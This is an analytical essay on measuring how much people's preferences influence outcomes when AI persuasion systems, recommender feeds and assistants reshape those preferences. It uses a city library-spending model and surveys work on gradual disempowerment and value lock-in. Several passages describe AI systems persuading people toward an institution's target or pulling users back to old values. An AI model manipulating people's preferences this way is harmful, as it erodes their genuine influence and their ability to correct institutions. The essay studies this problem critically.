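# Measuring human influence when AI systems and outcomes shape what people want

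## How preferences and outcomes shape each other, and why that disturbs measures of influence

Measures of influence quantify how much the things a society produces, such as laws, budgets, prices and films, depend on what its members want. The usual method is to ask how different an outcome would have been if people had wanted something else. If a city council would build the same three libraries whether residents wanted one or ten, the residents have no influence over libraries, even if they like the three they have. Political scientists use this method to compare the influence of rich and poor citizens. Some AI researchers now want a version that could track whether people in general are losing influence as automated systems take over more work and decisions.

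The method is straightforward when preferences come from outside the system under study, but often they don't. People get used to what they have, advertisers and political parties try to influence them, and software picks what they read. Economists call a preference endogenous when the outcomes or institutions it ought to influence have partly caused it. The counterfactual question then becomes several questions with different answers, because "if people had wanted something else" doesn't specify whether the new preference must survive the pressures that shaped the old one. An institution can also instill wishes in people and then follow those wishes faithfully.

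### Responsiveness and congruence

Responsiveness is how much an outcome changes when people's preferences change. Congruence is how closely outcomes match preferences at a given time, whatever caused the match. The two are easy to confuse because a government that responds to its citizens will usually end up near what they want. But a council that never looks at a survey may happen to share its residents' tastes, which gives perfect congruence and no responsiveness. Another council may raise spending by a dollar for every extra dollar residents want but always spend forty dollars a head less than they would choose, which makes it fully responsive but far from congruent.

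Real data also show a gap between getting the policies one wants and influencing policy. Martin Gilens, a political scientist, compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with what the government then did. Affluent, middle-income and poor Americans got the policies they preferred at only modestly different rates, but their apparent influence on policy differed greatly. Middle-income people often get what they want because affluent people want it too. Gilens and Benjamin Page called this "democracy by coincidence", which Gilens considers a debased form of democracy, if it is democracy at all. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, reasoning from the theory of equality, similarly concludes that citizens have a claim to an equal opportunity to influence decisions but no comparable claim to have their policy preferences satisfied.

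The political theorist Brian Barry had drawn much the same line between power and luck, and *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his terms. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try. The more opposition an actor can overcome, the more power it has. If Mexico's interests happen to lie closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. Lukes and Haglund worry that, because powerful groups help to shape what other people take their own interests to be, a group that gets its way because everyone has come to agree with it will look lucky on Barry's definition.

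Congruence and responsiveness are also hard to measure for different reasons. Measuring congruence requires putting preferences and outcomes on a common scale, which is hard when survey respondents say they want "more" spending on health and the money goes to insurers. Responsiveness needs no common scale, but measuring it means showing that preferences affect outcomes, and the causation may run the other way. For example, citizens of countries with large welfare states tend to favour large welfare states. Their support may have led governments to create the programmes, or it may have grown over decades of living with them, and telling these apart in data is a hard statistical problem.

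### Why researchers want a measure of human influence

Much of the recent interest in measuring the influence of people in general, rather than of one income group against another, comes from an argument about AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people, they say, partly because people steer them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, governments depend largely on taxes on their citizens, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If AI systems take over the work, that need goes away, and Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and purchases to lose their influence too. They compare the result to states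 funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

Each step in such a process might look harmless or even profitable, so Kulveit and colleagues want indicators that would detect the process early. Their candidates include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely consumed media that humans create, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether citizens can follow it. They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point to check against.

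Kulveit and colleagues call a societal system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, which is congruence. They call people disempowered if those people cannot command resources or influence outcomes, which is much closer to a lack of responsiveness. An institution that shapes what people want could therefore be well aligned in this sense while the people under it are disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues see part of this difficulty. In a footnote to their discussion of culture, they say that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, and they reply that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable to study, but it concerns welfare rather than influence.

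A follow-up, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025), extends this point. Healthy democracies have constitutions and representatives, and they also have citizens who want them. Much of what people want and vote for comes from the larger structures they live in, so Douglas concludes that giving individuals more power over those structures would address only half the problem. Douglas also lists the choice of indicators as an open question.

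Several indicators have been proposed, but most leave out preference change. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted metrics exist and offer three of their own. These measure how decisive coalitions (groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision) are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to those smallest coalitions. They would detect an AI system gaining a vote or a human losing one, but not a campaign that changed every voter's mind and left the voting rules alone. Counting AI use has a different weakness. As the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, if everyone uses AI to write their code, they may have lost control of something or they may simply be getting more done.

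The same post suggests self-report as one sign of disempowerment, but evidence from real conversations gives reason to be careful with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably in the moment, but poorly when they appear to have acted on what the model told them. The study's paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), also looked at preference models, which developers train to predict which responses people will like and then use to train chatbots. On the researchers' test set, a standard preference model neither strongly rewarded disempowering responses nor reliably penalised them. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of empowerment, and training on it may not do much to reduce disempowerment.

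Economists face the same problem when they judge welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which is about economies in which AI can do most of what people do, argues that this standard becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe.

### Three routes by which preferences change

People change their minds for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the institution under study. The ones that cause problems for a measure of influence are adaptation to outcomes, persuasion, and the selection of what people see, because through each of these the institution or its outcomes can change what people want.

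An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what is available, so that people want less of what they cannot have. Residents who have lived for twenty years with one library that opens two days a week may sincerely say that one library is about right. Adaptation can also push wants upward. The economist Galbraith (1958) described in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, how households come to want what other households consume, so that wants rise with the output that satisfies them.

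Persuasion is the deliberate use of messages to move other people towards a goal. Galbraith's example was advertising, whose central function he thought was to create desires that did not exist before. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed this up, because AI systems could generate and test cultural material far faster than human campaigners and find out which psychological weaknesses it exploits. Experiments can measure how large the effects of AI persuasion are today.

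A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a user sees, usually by predicted engagement. It can change what people want without sending them any message, merely by changing what they encounter. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for limiting how far AI systems shift their users' preferences, notes that the shift may be an unintended by-product of optimisation, and gives shorter attention spans and less interest in long reading as an example. Moon and Boudreaux use the term agenda control for a similar effect in collective decisions, where AI systems shape which alternatives reach the human decision-makers. For example, a committee might vote freely but see only four of forty possible options.

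In practice the routes overlap. Suppose a news app stops showing stories about libraries, which is selection. A year later, its readers have adapted to rarely hearing about libraries, and a campaign to close one meets less resistance.

### Changes of belief and changes of preference

A resident who used to want 100 units of library spending might now want 60 because she learned that the same service costs less than she thought, or because she stopped caring about libraries. A pollster would get the same answer from her in either case.

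In *Persuasion*, a review of the economic evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) divide theories of persuasion into belief-based and preference-based models. In belief-based models, a message works by changing what people take to be true. Some of these models assume ideal reasoners, and others allow for people who forget things or count the same news twice. Preference-based models cover everything that changes behaviour independently of belief, including emotional appeals and advertising that directly alters how much people enjoy a product. DellaVigna and Gentzkow admit that this stretches the word "preference". The difference matters for welfare. In a simple belief-based model with a single rational listener, persuasion cannot leave the listener worse off, because they can discount whatever is uninformative. This is not guaranteed if listeners reason badly or if the message works on their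 tastes.

Some evidence does favour the belief-based account, at least for ordinary products. One study in the review tracked households' purchases of a new yogurt brand and their exposure to its television advertisements. For households that had never bought the yogurt, one more advertisement a week had as large an effect as a ten-cent price cut. For households that had bought it, the effect was a fifth of that size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this result if people mostly used the advertisements to learn about a product they didn't know. It isn't conclusive, because a taste that forms early and then doesn't change would produce a similar pattern.

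Influence is hard to measure because a policy preference mixes aims with beliefs about how to achieve them. Lukes and Haglund give the example of the campaign to repeal the US estate tax, which Republicans often presented as a way to help small farmers, although farm property made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed. Suppose a voter backed repeal to help those farmers, without any change in her values. If repeal passes, she gets the policy she asked for but almost none of the help for farmers that she wanted from it. A researcher will therefore find her influential if they record her policy view, but not if they record her aim.

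### A small model

A model with three quantities is enough to show how far the different measures can diverge. Suppose the residents of a city want a level of library spending *P*, the city delivers a level *O*, and the city's administration has a target of its own, *G*. In each period the administration compromises between the residents and its own target:

*O* = *rP* + (1 − *r*)*G*

Here *r* is the weight it gives to residents, from 0 if it ignores them to 1 if it does exactly as they ask. Residents' preferences then move, and in the next period they are:

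next *P* = *P* + *m*(*O* − *P*) + *k*(*G* − *P*)

The rate *m* is how fast residents adapt to what they get. The rate *k* is the strength of an AI persuasion system that pulls them towards the administration's target. (The model has no separate term for selection. A feed that steers residents towards *G* would simply add to *k*.)

Suppose the administration wants no libraries, so *G* = 0. Residents start at *P* = 100, and *r* = 0.5, *m* = 0.2, *k* = 0.2. In the first period the city spends 50. Adaptation moves *P* a fifth of the way from 100 to 50, a drop of 10, and persuasion moves it a fifth of the way from 100 to zero, a drop of another 20. Residents now want 70. The city then spends 35, and adaptation and persuasion lower *P* to 49. The distance between *P* and *G* is multiplied by 0.7 each period, or in general by 1 − *m*(1 − *r*) − *k*. After ten periods residents want 2.8 and the city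 spends 1.4.

We can now measure these residents' influence with two versions of responsiveness, one for a sustained change in preferences and one for a one-off change. A sustained change is a hypothetical change that lasts for the whole period under study. Here, residents want one unit more than they otherwise would in every period, whatever anyone does to dissuade them. A one-off change happens only at the start, and preferences then evolve as they otherwise would. One can also use a pre-influence baseline instead of preferences at period ten, meaning the preferences people had before an influence or would have now without it. The second column of numbers is for a city that is identical except that *r* = 1.

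| At period ten | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What residents want, *P* | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| What the city spends, *O* | 1.4 | 10.7 |
| Visible gap between *P* and *O* | 1.4 | 0 |
| Effect on *O* of a sustained one-unit change in *P* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effect on *O* of a one-off one-unit change in *P* at the start | 0.014 | 0.107 |
| What residents would want without persuasion | 34.9 | 100 |
| Distance from that preference to actual spending | 33.5 | 89.3 |
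| Distance from the starting preference to actual spending | 98.6 | 89.3 |

In the city where *r* = 0.5, the visible gap, which is what a survey at period ten would find, looks excellent because it has fallen from 50 to 1.4. But spending has also fallen from 50 to 1.4, so congruence improved only because residents' demands fell faster than the city's spending. Congruence also ranks administrations in the wrong order here. An administration that ignored residents completely, with *r* = 0, would have a gap of only 0.6 at period ten, because its residents would have adapted to receiving nothing. If someone had switched off the persuasion system in the *r* = 0.5 city at the start and changed nothing else, the gap at period ten would be 17.4, about twelve times as large as with the system on.

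The sustained response is 0.5, which equals *r*. It measures how the administration responds to residents' wishes but does not measure where those wishes come from, so doubling the strength of the persuasion system would leave it at 0.5. This can be useful when an analyst wants to know whether residents' wishes affect spending.

The one-off response is 0.5 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.014. If residents had started out wanting 101 instead of 100, spending ten periods later would have been higher by that amount. The response shrinks as the wait before measurement grows. If residents changed what they wanted by one unit just one period before the measurement, spending would still move by 0.35. The response also combines the effects of adaptation and persuasion. Adaptation alone would give 0.174, so a low one-off response doesn't prove that anyone was manipulated.

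How far spending falls below what residents want depends on the baseline. Actual spending is 33.5 below the 34.9 that residents would want without persuasion, and 98.6 below what they wanted at the start. The 65-unit difference comes entirely from residents adapting to a city that was spending half of what they asked for. Arithmetic can't determine whether to count that difference as a loss of influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal model of a person who consults an AI adviser, measures from the starting point, defining loss by how well people can still secure their original goals. It leaves to future work the case in which the adviser changes the goals themselves, which it describes as "hands free and aim moved".

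### When the city does exactly what residents ask

When *r* = 1, the administration spends exactly what residents want in every period, so they have no gap to adapt to. Only persuasion changes what they want, and it multiplies their preference by 0.8 each period. After ten periods they want and get 10.7. Without persuasion they would still want 100.

This is circular responsiveness, in which outcomes follow preferences that the system itself has produced. The visible gap is zero and the sustained response is 1, the best possible value for each. Yet the administration, which wanted no libraries, has moved nine-tenths of the way to that goal without ever overruling the residents.

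Residents do better under *r* = 1 than under *r* = 0.5 when measured by the visible gap, by both kinds of response or by distance from the starting preference. They do much worse when measured by distance from what they would want without persuasion, which is 89.3 under *r* = 1 and 33.5 under *r* = 0.5. This is because adaptation alone would have lowered preferences to 34.9 in the half-responsive city, so less of the change there is attributed to persuasion. A baseline that removes persuasion but keeps adaptation therefore makes an institution look better if it had already disappointed people into wanting little. So the choice of which preferences to measure against can change which of two institutions looks better, as well as how good either one looks.

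Economists debated circular responsiveness long before AI became a concern. Galbraith argued that if production creates the wants it satisfies, those wants cannot justify more production. He called this pattern the dependence effect. Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. He argued that hardly any wants are innate beyond food, shelter and sex. People would feel no need for novels if nobody had written any, but it would be absurd to infer that literature is worth little. Producers do try to shape tastes, he argued, but consumers are also influenced by other producers and by their neighbours' example, so no producer can determine what they want.

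Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants. The model describes something close to that case, with one persuader who has a fixed target, no rivals, and a pull that never weakens. If many persuaders wanted different things, their pulls would partly cancel and *P* might wander instead of falling to anyone's target. Hayek's reply is strong against the claim that any socially caused want is suspect, but much weaker against a single system that talks to most of the population with one aim. How close AI comes to being such a system depends on how strong and persistent its persuasion is and on how many independent systems people use.

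A measure that uses only *P*, *O* and *G* also cannot distinguish manipulation from honest explanation. If the persuasion system were replaced by an honest engineer who kept explaining that the library buildings are unsafe and beyond repair, every number in the table would stay the same. Yet most people would say that these residents had learned something, not that they had lost influence.

### Five views on which preferences to use

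One view is that analysts should hold a hypothetical change in preferences fixed for the whole period and measure how far outcomes move, which gives 0.5 in the half-responsive city and 1 in the other. A second view is that the change should feed back through adaptation and persuasion, as an actual change of mind would, which gives 0.014 and 0.107 respectively. Supporters of a pre-influence baseline compare outcomes with what people wanted before an influence, or would want now without it. *Constructive Alignment* makes a similar comparison when it caps how far an AI system may move people's preferences from the path they would take under a reference policy. A fourth view is that preferences should be judged by how people came by them. In the terms of *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, it matters whether people had meaningful options, understood the consequences, and could refuse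 or later revise their ends. Supporters of a fifth view don't try to find the right preferences and instead measure power over everything people might want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does this by defining human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals.

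## The view that preferences should be held fixed

Analysts who hold preferences fixed narrow the question to how much more the city would spend on libraries if residents wanted more library spending and went on wanting it. The answer depends only on the rule by which the administration turns wishes into spending, not on why residents want libraries, how fast they get used to going without them, or who has been trying to change their minds. The analyst therefore doesn't need a theory of how wants arise, which is a considerable advantage because there is no settled theory.

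This narrowness also makes it easier to compare institutions. Suppose two administrations both give residents a weight of 0.5, but an AI persuasion system operates in only one of the cities. The one-off response after ten periods is twelve times as large in the city without the system, although both administrations follow the same rule. The sustained response is the same in both cities, which is the right result if the aim is to measure how the administrations treat residents' wishes.

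### The controlled direct effect

Statisticians who study cause and effect call this kind of quantity a controlled direct effect. It is the effect of one thing on another when the analyst fixes the variables in between, so that no influence passes through them. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy causes clots too, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so comparing women who take it with women who don't mixes any harm the pill does directly with the benefit of fewer pregnancies. The direct effect excludes that benefit. Pearl values it because it reflects a stable biological relationship, which researchers can apply to other societies even if marriage and pregnancy rates differ.

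In Pearl's notation, the effect of moving *X* from *x\** to *x* is *Y*(*x*, *z*) − *Y*(*x\**, *z*), where *z* is the level at which everything else that directly affects *Y* stays. In the library model, *Y* is spending, *X* is what residents want, and the only other direct cause is the administration's target *G*. If residents want one unit more, spending changes by:

[*r*(*P* + 1) + (1 − *r*)*G*] − [*rP* + (1 − *r*)*G*] = *r*

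This is 0.5 in the half-responsive city.

The result depends on which wishes the analyst holds fixed. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, the statistician James Robins studied treatments given in sequence and asked whether the first would still affect the outcome if everyone received the second. Similarly, we can ask whether residents' starting wishes for libraries would still affect spending in period ten if the analyst fixed their wishes in that period. They would not, because spending in any period depends only on what residents want in that period. To get 0.5, the analyst must add the extra unit in every period, rather than add it at the start and hold later wishes at their old level.

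The answer is 0.5 at every level of *P* and *G* only because the model is linear. In other systems the level matters, and *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that there is a separate controlled direct effect for each value at which the intermediate variable is fixed. The level of the preference can matter too. Suppose an administration ignores the first 20 units that residents ask for and spends half of anything above that. One extra unit of demand then raises spending by 0.5 if residents want 100, and by nothing if they want 10. If a persuasion campaign has moved them from 100 to 10, the analyst has to decide which level to use, and the controlled direct effect gives no basis for choosing.

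### Economists who treat tastes as stable

The best-known defence of fixed preferences in economics is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, as stable over time and the same for everyone. They argued that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, and never by changes in taste, because economists who attribute a change to tastes stop looking for an explanation. They admitted that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how much it could explain.

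Stigler and Becker supposed that people ultimately want things they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it. On their account, the listener's taste hasn't changed, but listening has built skill, so each hour now yields more enjoyment. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the euphoria that a dose yields. Users will take more heroin to make up for this if their demand for euphoria doesn't fall much when the same euphoria requires a larger dose. Stigler and Becker treated advertising similarly, in direct opposition to Galbraith. In their view, an advertisement leads a household to believe, correctly or not, that a product delivers more of something the household already wanted.

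Stigler and Becker's argument supports a fixed measure of influence less than it seems to. They hold constant the desire for something like musical enjoyment or social distinction, while demand for a particular good can change a great deal. A resident's answer to a pollster about library spending expresses demand for a particular good. If a persuasion system convinced residents that libraries do nothing for their children, Stigler and Becker could say that no taste had changed, even though *P* had fallen from 100 to 2.8. An analyst who followed them strictly would hold fixed the wish for well-read children and ask how well the city served it, which is much harder to survey. Stigler and Becker also conceded that they had partly translated "unstable tastes" into other variables, so some of their disagreement with Galbraith is about where to record a change.

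### Political economists who take opinion as given

Much research on how voters affect policy also treats their preferences as formed outside the political process. Ahrens (2024), in *The impact of public opinion on voting and policymaking*, calls this the exogenous preferences perspective and describes it as a causal chain. People's social and economic position shapes the policies they want, these preferences shape their votes, votes shape who governs, and who governs shapes policy. For example, the political scientist Philipp Rehm argues that workers at greater risk of losing their jobs demand more social protection, and that elections turn this demand into welfare programmes.

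Ahrens identifies two assumptions behind the chain. The first is that voters' policy preferences don't depend on what parties and politicians tell them. The second is that politics ultimately depends on the social and economic structure, because preferences depend on it. He expects few researchers would accept the whole model, but many think it explains a meaningful share of politics.

The model does not easily explain rising inequality. As incomes grow more unequal, more people stand to gain from redistribution, so the model predicts that voters will demand it and governments will provide it. Yet inequality of disposable income has risen in many democracies. Ahrens argues instead that most voters hold a few abstract core beliefs, such as a belief in limited government, and take many of their specific policy views from politicians they trust. Right-leaning parties and business lobbies have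 persuaded many voters that wealth and inheritance taxes are dangerous, and left-leaning parties have often avoided the subject.

Ahrens combines the two accounts by describing public opinion as an "elastic corridor". Parties have reason to stay inside the range of positions their voters will accept, but they can shape opinion within it, and after a shock such as a financial crisis they may be able to shift the range itself. The range is narrower when an issue is prominent and easy to understand. This suggests that an analyst can reasonably hold some preferences fixed for longer than others. Core beliefs form mainly in youth and change slowly, so holding them fixed for several years causes little distortion, but a view on the details of unemployment insurance may change in that time.

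The controlled direct effect doesn't require either of Ahrens's two assumptions. It is well defined even if politicians have shaped every opinion in the country, because the analyst changes the preference hypothetically and makes no claim about where it came from. The view is therefore easier to defend as a way of measuring influence than as a description of voters.

### Who produced the preference

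The obvious objection is that the fixed measure leaves out who produced the preference, and so gives circular responsiveness a perfect score.

Defenders can answer that how people came to have their preferences is a separate question and needs its own measure. Pearl quotes a US court that similarly asked whether an employer would have taken the same action if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". That test does not cover how applicants got their qualifications, so an employer could pass it in a town whose schools neglect black children. The test would still be useful for judging the employer, but the town would need another one to judge its schools.

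The second measure is simple to calculate in the library model. It is how much more spending residents would want at period ten if the administration's target had been one unit higher throughout. In the fully responsive city it is 0.89, because persuasion leaves only 0.107 of residents' original distance from the target. Residents' effect on spending there is 1, but that figure alone doesn't show that spending is responding to preferences the administration has itself influenced.

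Published research doesn't always include the second measure. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page estimated that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on US policy once they accounted for affluent citizens and interest groups. They acknowledged that their results "speak less clearly" to elites' ability to shape what the public wants. Such shaping might help explain the 0.78 correlation between the preferences of average and affluent citizens. But they pointed out that it could not have greatly inflated their estimate of average citizens' influence, which was already close to zero.

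That answer is sound, but only because the estimate was low. If citizens' wishes have no effect on policy, who formed those wishes hardly affects the finding. A high estimate is more ambiguous, because a government that creates wishes and then obeys them would also produce one. The second measure is therefore most necessary when the first is high, which is also when a government has the least reason to ask for it, because the result already looks good.

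### Long periods and updated snapshots

A sustained change becomes less plausible as the period gets longer. Over forty years, it would require residents to keep wanting more libraries than they otherwise would, whatever they read, whatever the libraries become and whatever their neighbours think, even though people's actual wants respond to events. The figure of 0.5 would badly mislead a campaigner deciding whether to spend this year changing residents' minds if most of the change will wear off before the city sets the budget she cares about.

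Defenders of this view can hold preferences fixed for a shorter period. Gilens and Page measured opinion on each proposal with a single survey and checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years. Most of the adoptions came within two. They also cite evidence that the public's collective preferences are generally fairly stable, which makes it reasonable to treat them as fixed for that long. In the library model, the sustained and one-off measures both give 0.5 if the analyst records spending in the same period as the change, and they diverge only as the analyst waits longer to record it.

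But a study of a short period can miss a slow change. Ten separate studies of the fully responsive city, one for each period, would each measure a response of 1, even though residents would go from wanting 100 units to wanting 10.7 over the ten periods.

Another reply is to keep the long period but update the snapshot of what people want. This brings shaped preferences back into the measure. Suppose an analyst in the fully responsive city wants to know how far spending at period ten falls short of residents' wishes. The shortfall is 89.3 measured against a survey from the start, 22 against a survey at period five, when residents want 32.8, and zero against a survey at period ten. With each later survey, the analyst counts more of what the persuasion system has done as the residents' own view.

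No interval between surveys is neutral. An analyst could update the snapshot only for changes that came about in an acceptable way, for example because residents learned something true. But that requires a theory of how wants arise, which the analyst had hoped to avoid.

### AI assistants that hold people to old values

Refusing to update also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies them with a mathematical model and simulations of 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a gradually updated record of its user's values and pulls the user's values towards that record. The user also learns from a social environment whose norms drift slowly or jump suddenly, and is better off the closer their values are to those norms.

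For one user in a steadily drifting environment, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far the user falls behind:

lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*) × drift per step

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its record, and *w* is how fast the user learns from the environment. At the simulations' default settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the user's values suit the world of 40 steps ago. Without the assistant's pull the lag would be 20 steps, and with a pull of 0.5 it would be 120. Raising *λ* to 0.5 at the default pull cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24.

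Sudden changes produced the same pattern. After an extreme shock, simulated users with weakly pulling assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly pulling assistants stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily. In the model, people rely on an assistant when its record matches their values, so they have no reason to leave if both are out of date together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

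The problem gets worse in an extension of the model where institutions follow what the population values. If institutions follow public values as fast as people learn from their surroundings, the model's formula implies that social norms change at half the speed that outside conditions would otherwise produce. With assistants at the default settings, the speed falls to a third, because the institutions are responding to people whom the assistants are holding back.

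Some of these results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The model defines people as better off when they are closer to current norms, so anything that slows their movement toward those norms must leave them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that an attachment to older values might protect people if, say, support for human rights were eroding. They propose an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when its user falls behind, but this has the same limitation, because the assistant would have to know which norms the user should adopt.

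The simulations are evidence against building a system that acts on an old record of people's values, such as an AI trained on users' initial preferences. They are weaker evidence against holding a preference fixed in a calculation, because the calculation itself doesn't influence anyone.

### Preference lock-in

Preference lock-in is a state in which past preferences are entrenched and later changes of mind have little effect. Writers on the long-term future often use "lock-in" more broadly. In *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on how lock-in might happen, it means that some feature of the world, typically a bad one, stays stable for centuries or longer. Another post, *What is lock-in*, quotes a definition under which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. *AGI and lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible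 to preserve detailed values and build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years.

Whether a fixed measure detects preference lock-in depends on what the analyst fixes. Suppose the city adopts an unamendable charter that sets library spending at the 100 units residents want today. A measure based on a snapshot of today's preferences will always give the city a perfect score. But if residents later come to want one unit more, and keep wanting it, spending won't change. The sustained response is therefore zero, which correctly indicates lock-in.

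The sustained response fails to detect lock-in that works through people's minds. Suppose there is no charter and the city spends its money however residents currently want, but their AI assistants draw them back towards their old wishes whenever those wishes start to change. The sustained response is now 1, because the analyst assumes that the new wish lasts. If a resident actually changed her mind, her assistant would draw her back, and a few years later she might want the same libraries as before.

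## The view that preferences should be allowed to feed back

An analyst can detect this kind of lock-in by changing a resident's wish once and letting the change feed back. If the resident's assistant undoes the change, the measured response will be close to zero.

The main argument for letting preferences feed back is that people form all their preferences inside institutions, so there are no others to measure. No real city has residents like those a sustained change describes. Removing today's pressures wouldn't reveal what residents really want, because parents, schools and employers have already shaped their wishes. Letting preferences feed back also captures a difference between societies that the sustained measure misses. If two city administrations follow the same rule but only one city has a persuasion system, a resident's change of mind lasts longer in the city without it, and it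 seems reasonable to say that a resident there has more influence over her city's future.

### How economic institutions shape wants

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that by not asking how people come to want what they do, economists had kept to Thomas Hobbes's fiction of men who sprang from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. He wrote that economists who ignore a policy's effect on preferences cannot accurately predict the policy's consequences or coherently evaluate them.

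Bowles identified five ways in which markets and other economic institutions affect preferences. They frame choices, so people may choose differently among the same options depending on whether a market-like process produced them. Outside rewards such as pay can alter the satisfaction people get from doing something well. Institutions also affect which norms spread, because they determine who deals with whom and whether a good reputation is worth having. The tasks people do at work influence their values, and economic life affects how they raise and school their children. Bowles admitted that few of these effects had evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic, though he thought most were plausible.

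Bowles uses "preferences" broadly, for any lasting reason for behaviour, including values, habits and addictions. The reason must persist outside the institution that produced it. A shop assistant who is polite because her employer fines rudeness has responded to an incentive. If she also becomes more polite at home, her preferences have probably changed. He cites an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours and found changes in their views on apparently unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society. The experiment was too short to show whether the new views lasted.

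Later experiments found similar effects. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005) found that people were less socially minded in more anonymous settings, and that market competition made them more opportunistic and less concerned for others. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that explicit incentives commonly affected altruism and other social motives, sometimes crowding them out and sometimes reinforcing them.

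People acquire most of their preferences without anyone trying to persuade them. Bowles compares this to acquiring an accent, and says that where studies exist, such unintended influences look at least as powerful as advertising or political indoctrination. Switching off the persuasion system would therefore leave much of the shaping in place. Some economists model how outcomes shape preferences and how preferences shape outcomes together. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, exposure to market risks forms people's attitudes to risk, and preferences in turn help determine economic outcomes.

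### Representatives who help to create opinions

In *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, Druckman (2013) points out that political scientists who study representation ask whether governments follow public opinion and take that opinion as given, while those who study opinion formation find that politicians and the media shape it. Politicians may therefore be responding to views they instilled themselves.

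Druckman describes a month-long experiment in which he and two colleagues randomly gave participants an argument for or against universal health care in the first week and the opposite argument in the fourth. Participants who heard nothing in between forgot the first argument and sided with the second. But those who heard the first argument again in weeks two and three rejected the second. So did those who chose their own reading in those weeks, because they mostly chose material that agreed with the first argument. Had the researchers reversed the order, the participants in these last two groups would have ended up with the opposite view, so a government that followed their final opinions would have adopted a policy determined by the researchers' random assignment.

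One response is to look for better opinions that politics has not influenced. Druckman examined five common standards for judging opinions, such as how well informed an opinion is and whether it reflects a person's deeper values, and found that political communication affects all of them.

Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, argues that the problem is what scholars expect of democracy, not mass democracy itself. In her view, representatives do help to create the opinions they represent, and should. In a 2022 Democracy Paradox interview, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, she gave the example that Americans in the 1970s did not start worrying about lead in their petrol on their own. Other people raised the issue and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded. Disch argues that waiting for citizens to organise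 themselves would favour the wealthy, who are the most likely to do so when they feel their property is under threat. A measure that counted only unprompted demands would therefore be biased towards the wealthy.

Disch proposes a test, which she calls reflexivity, to tell leadership from manipulation. As Druckman presents it, a process of representation is more democratic the more it draws out people's objections, including those they have not yet put into words. Parties, advocacy groups and the media must also compete, so that people don't passively absorb what any one source tells them. Druckman turns this test into more practical questions about whether and how people learn that a policy affects them, and whether they can do anything about it.

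Disch uses the Iraq war as her example of failure. On the account she relies on, American and British leaders had already decided to invade, then staged an investigation into Iraq's weapons to win public support. She considers this worse than lying. The case matters for a measure of influence because objections could not have changed the decision, even though the investigation made it look open.

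Disch is one of many theorists who refuse to judge democracy by responsiveness alone. *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory* (2015) reports that normative theorists almost universally reject that standard, while empirical researchers often assume it. But it also urges theorists to respect citizens' existing opinions more, even when those opinions formed under imperfect conditions, and to worry more about evidence that the typical voter has little independent effect on policy. Reflexivity doesn't remove that worry, because a city could hold a lively debate about its libraries and then ignore it.

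### When a series of improvements runs in a circle

When people's preferences change, it is harder to say whether a society is improving. Residents might approve every change in a series and still end up where they started, having paid for each one. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied when this can be ruled out.

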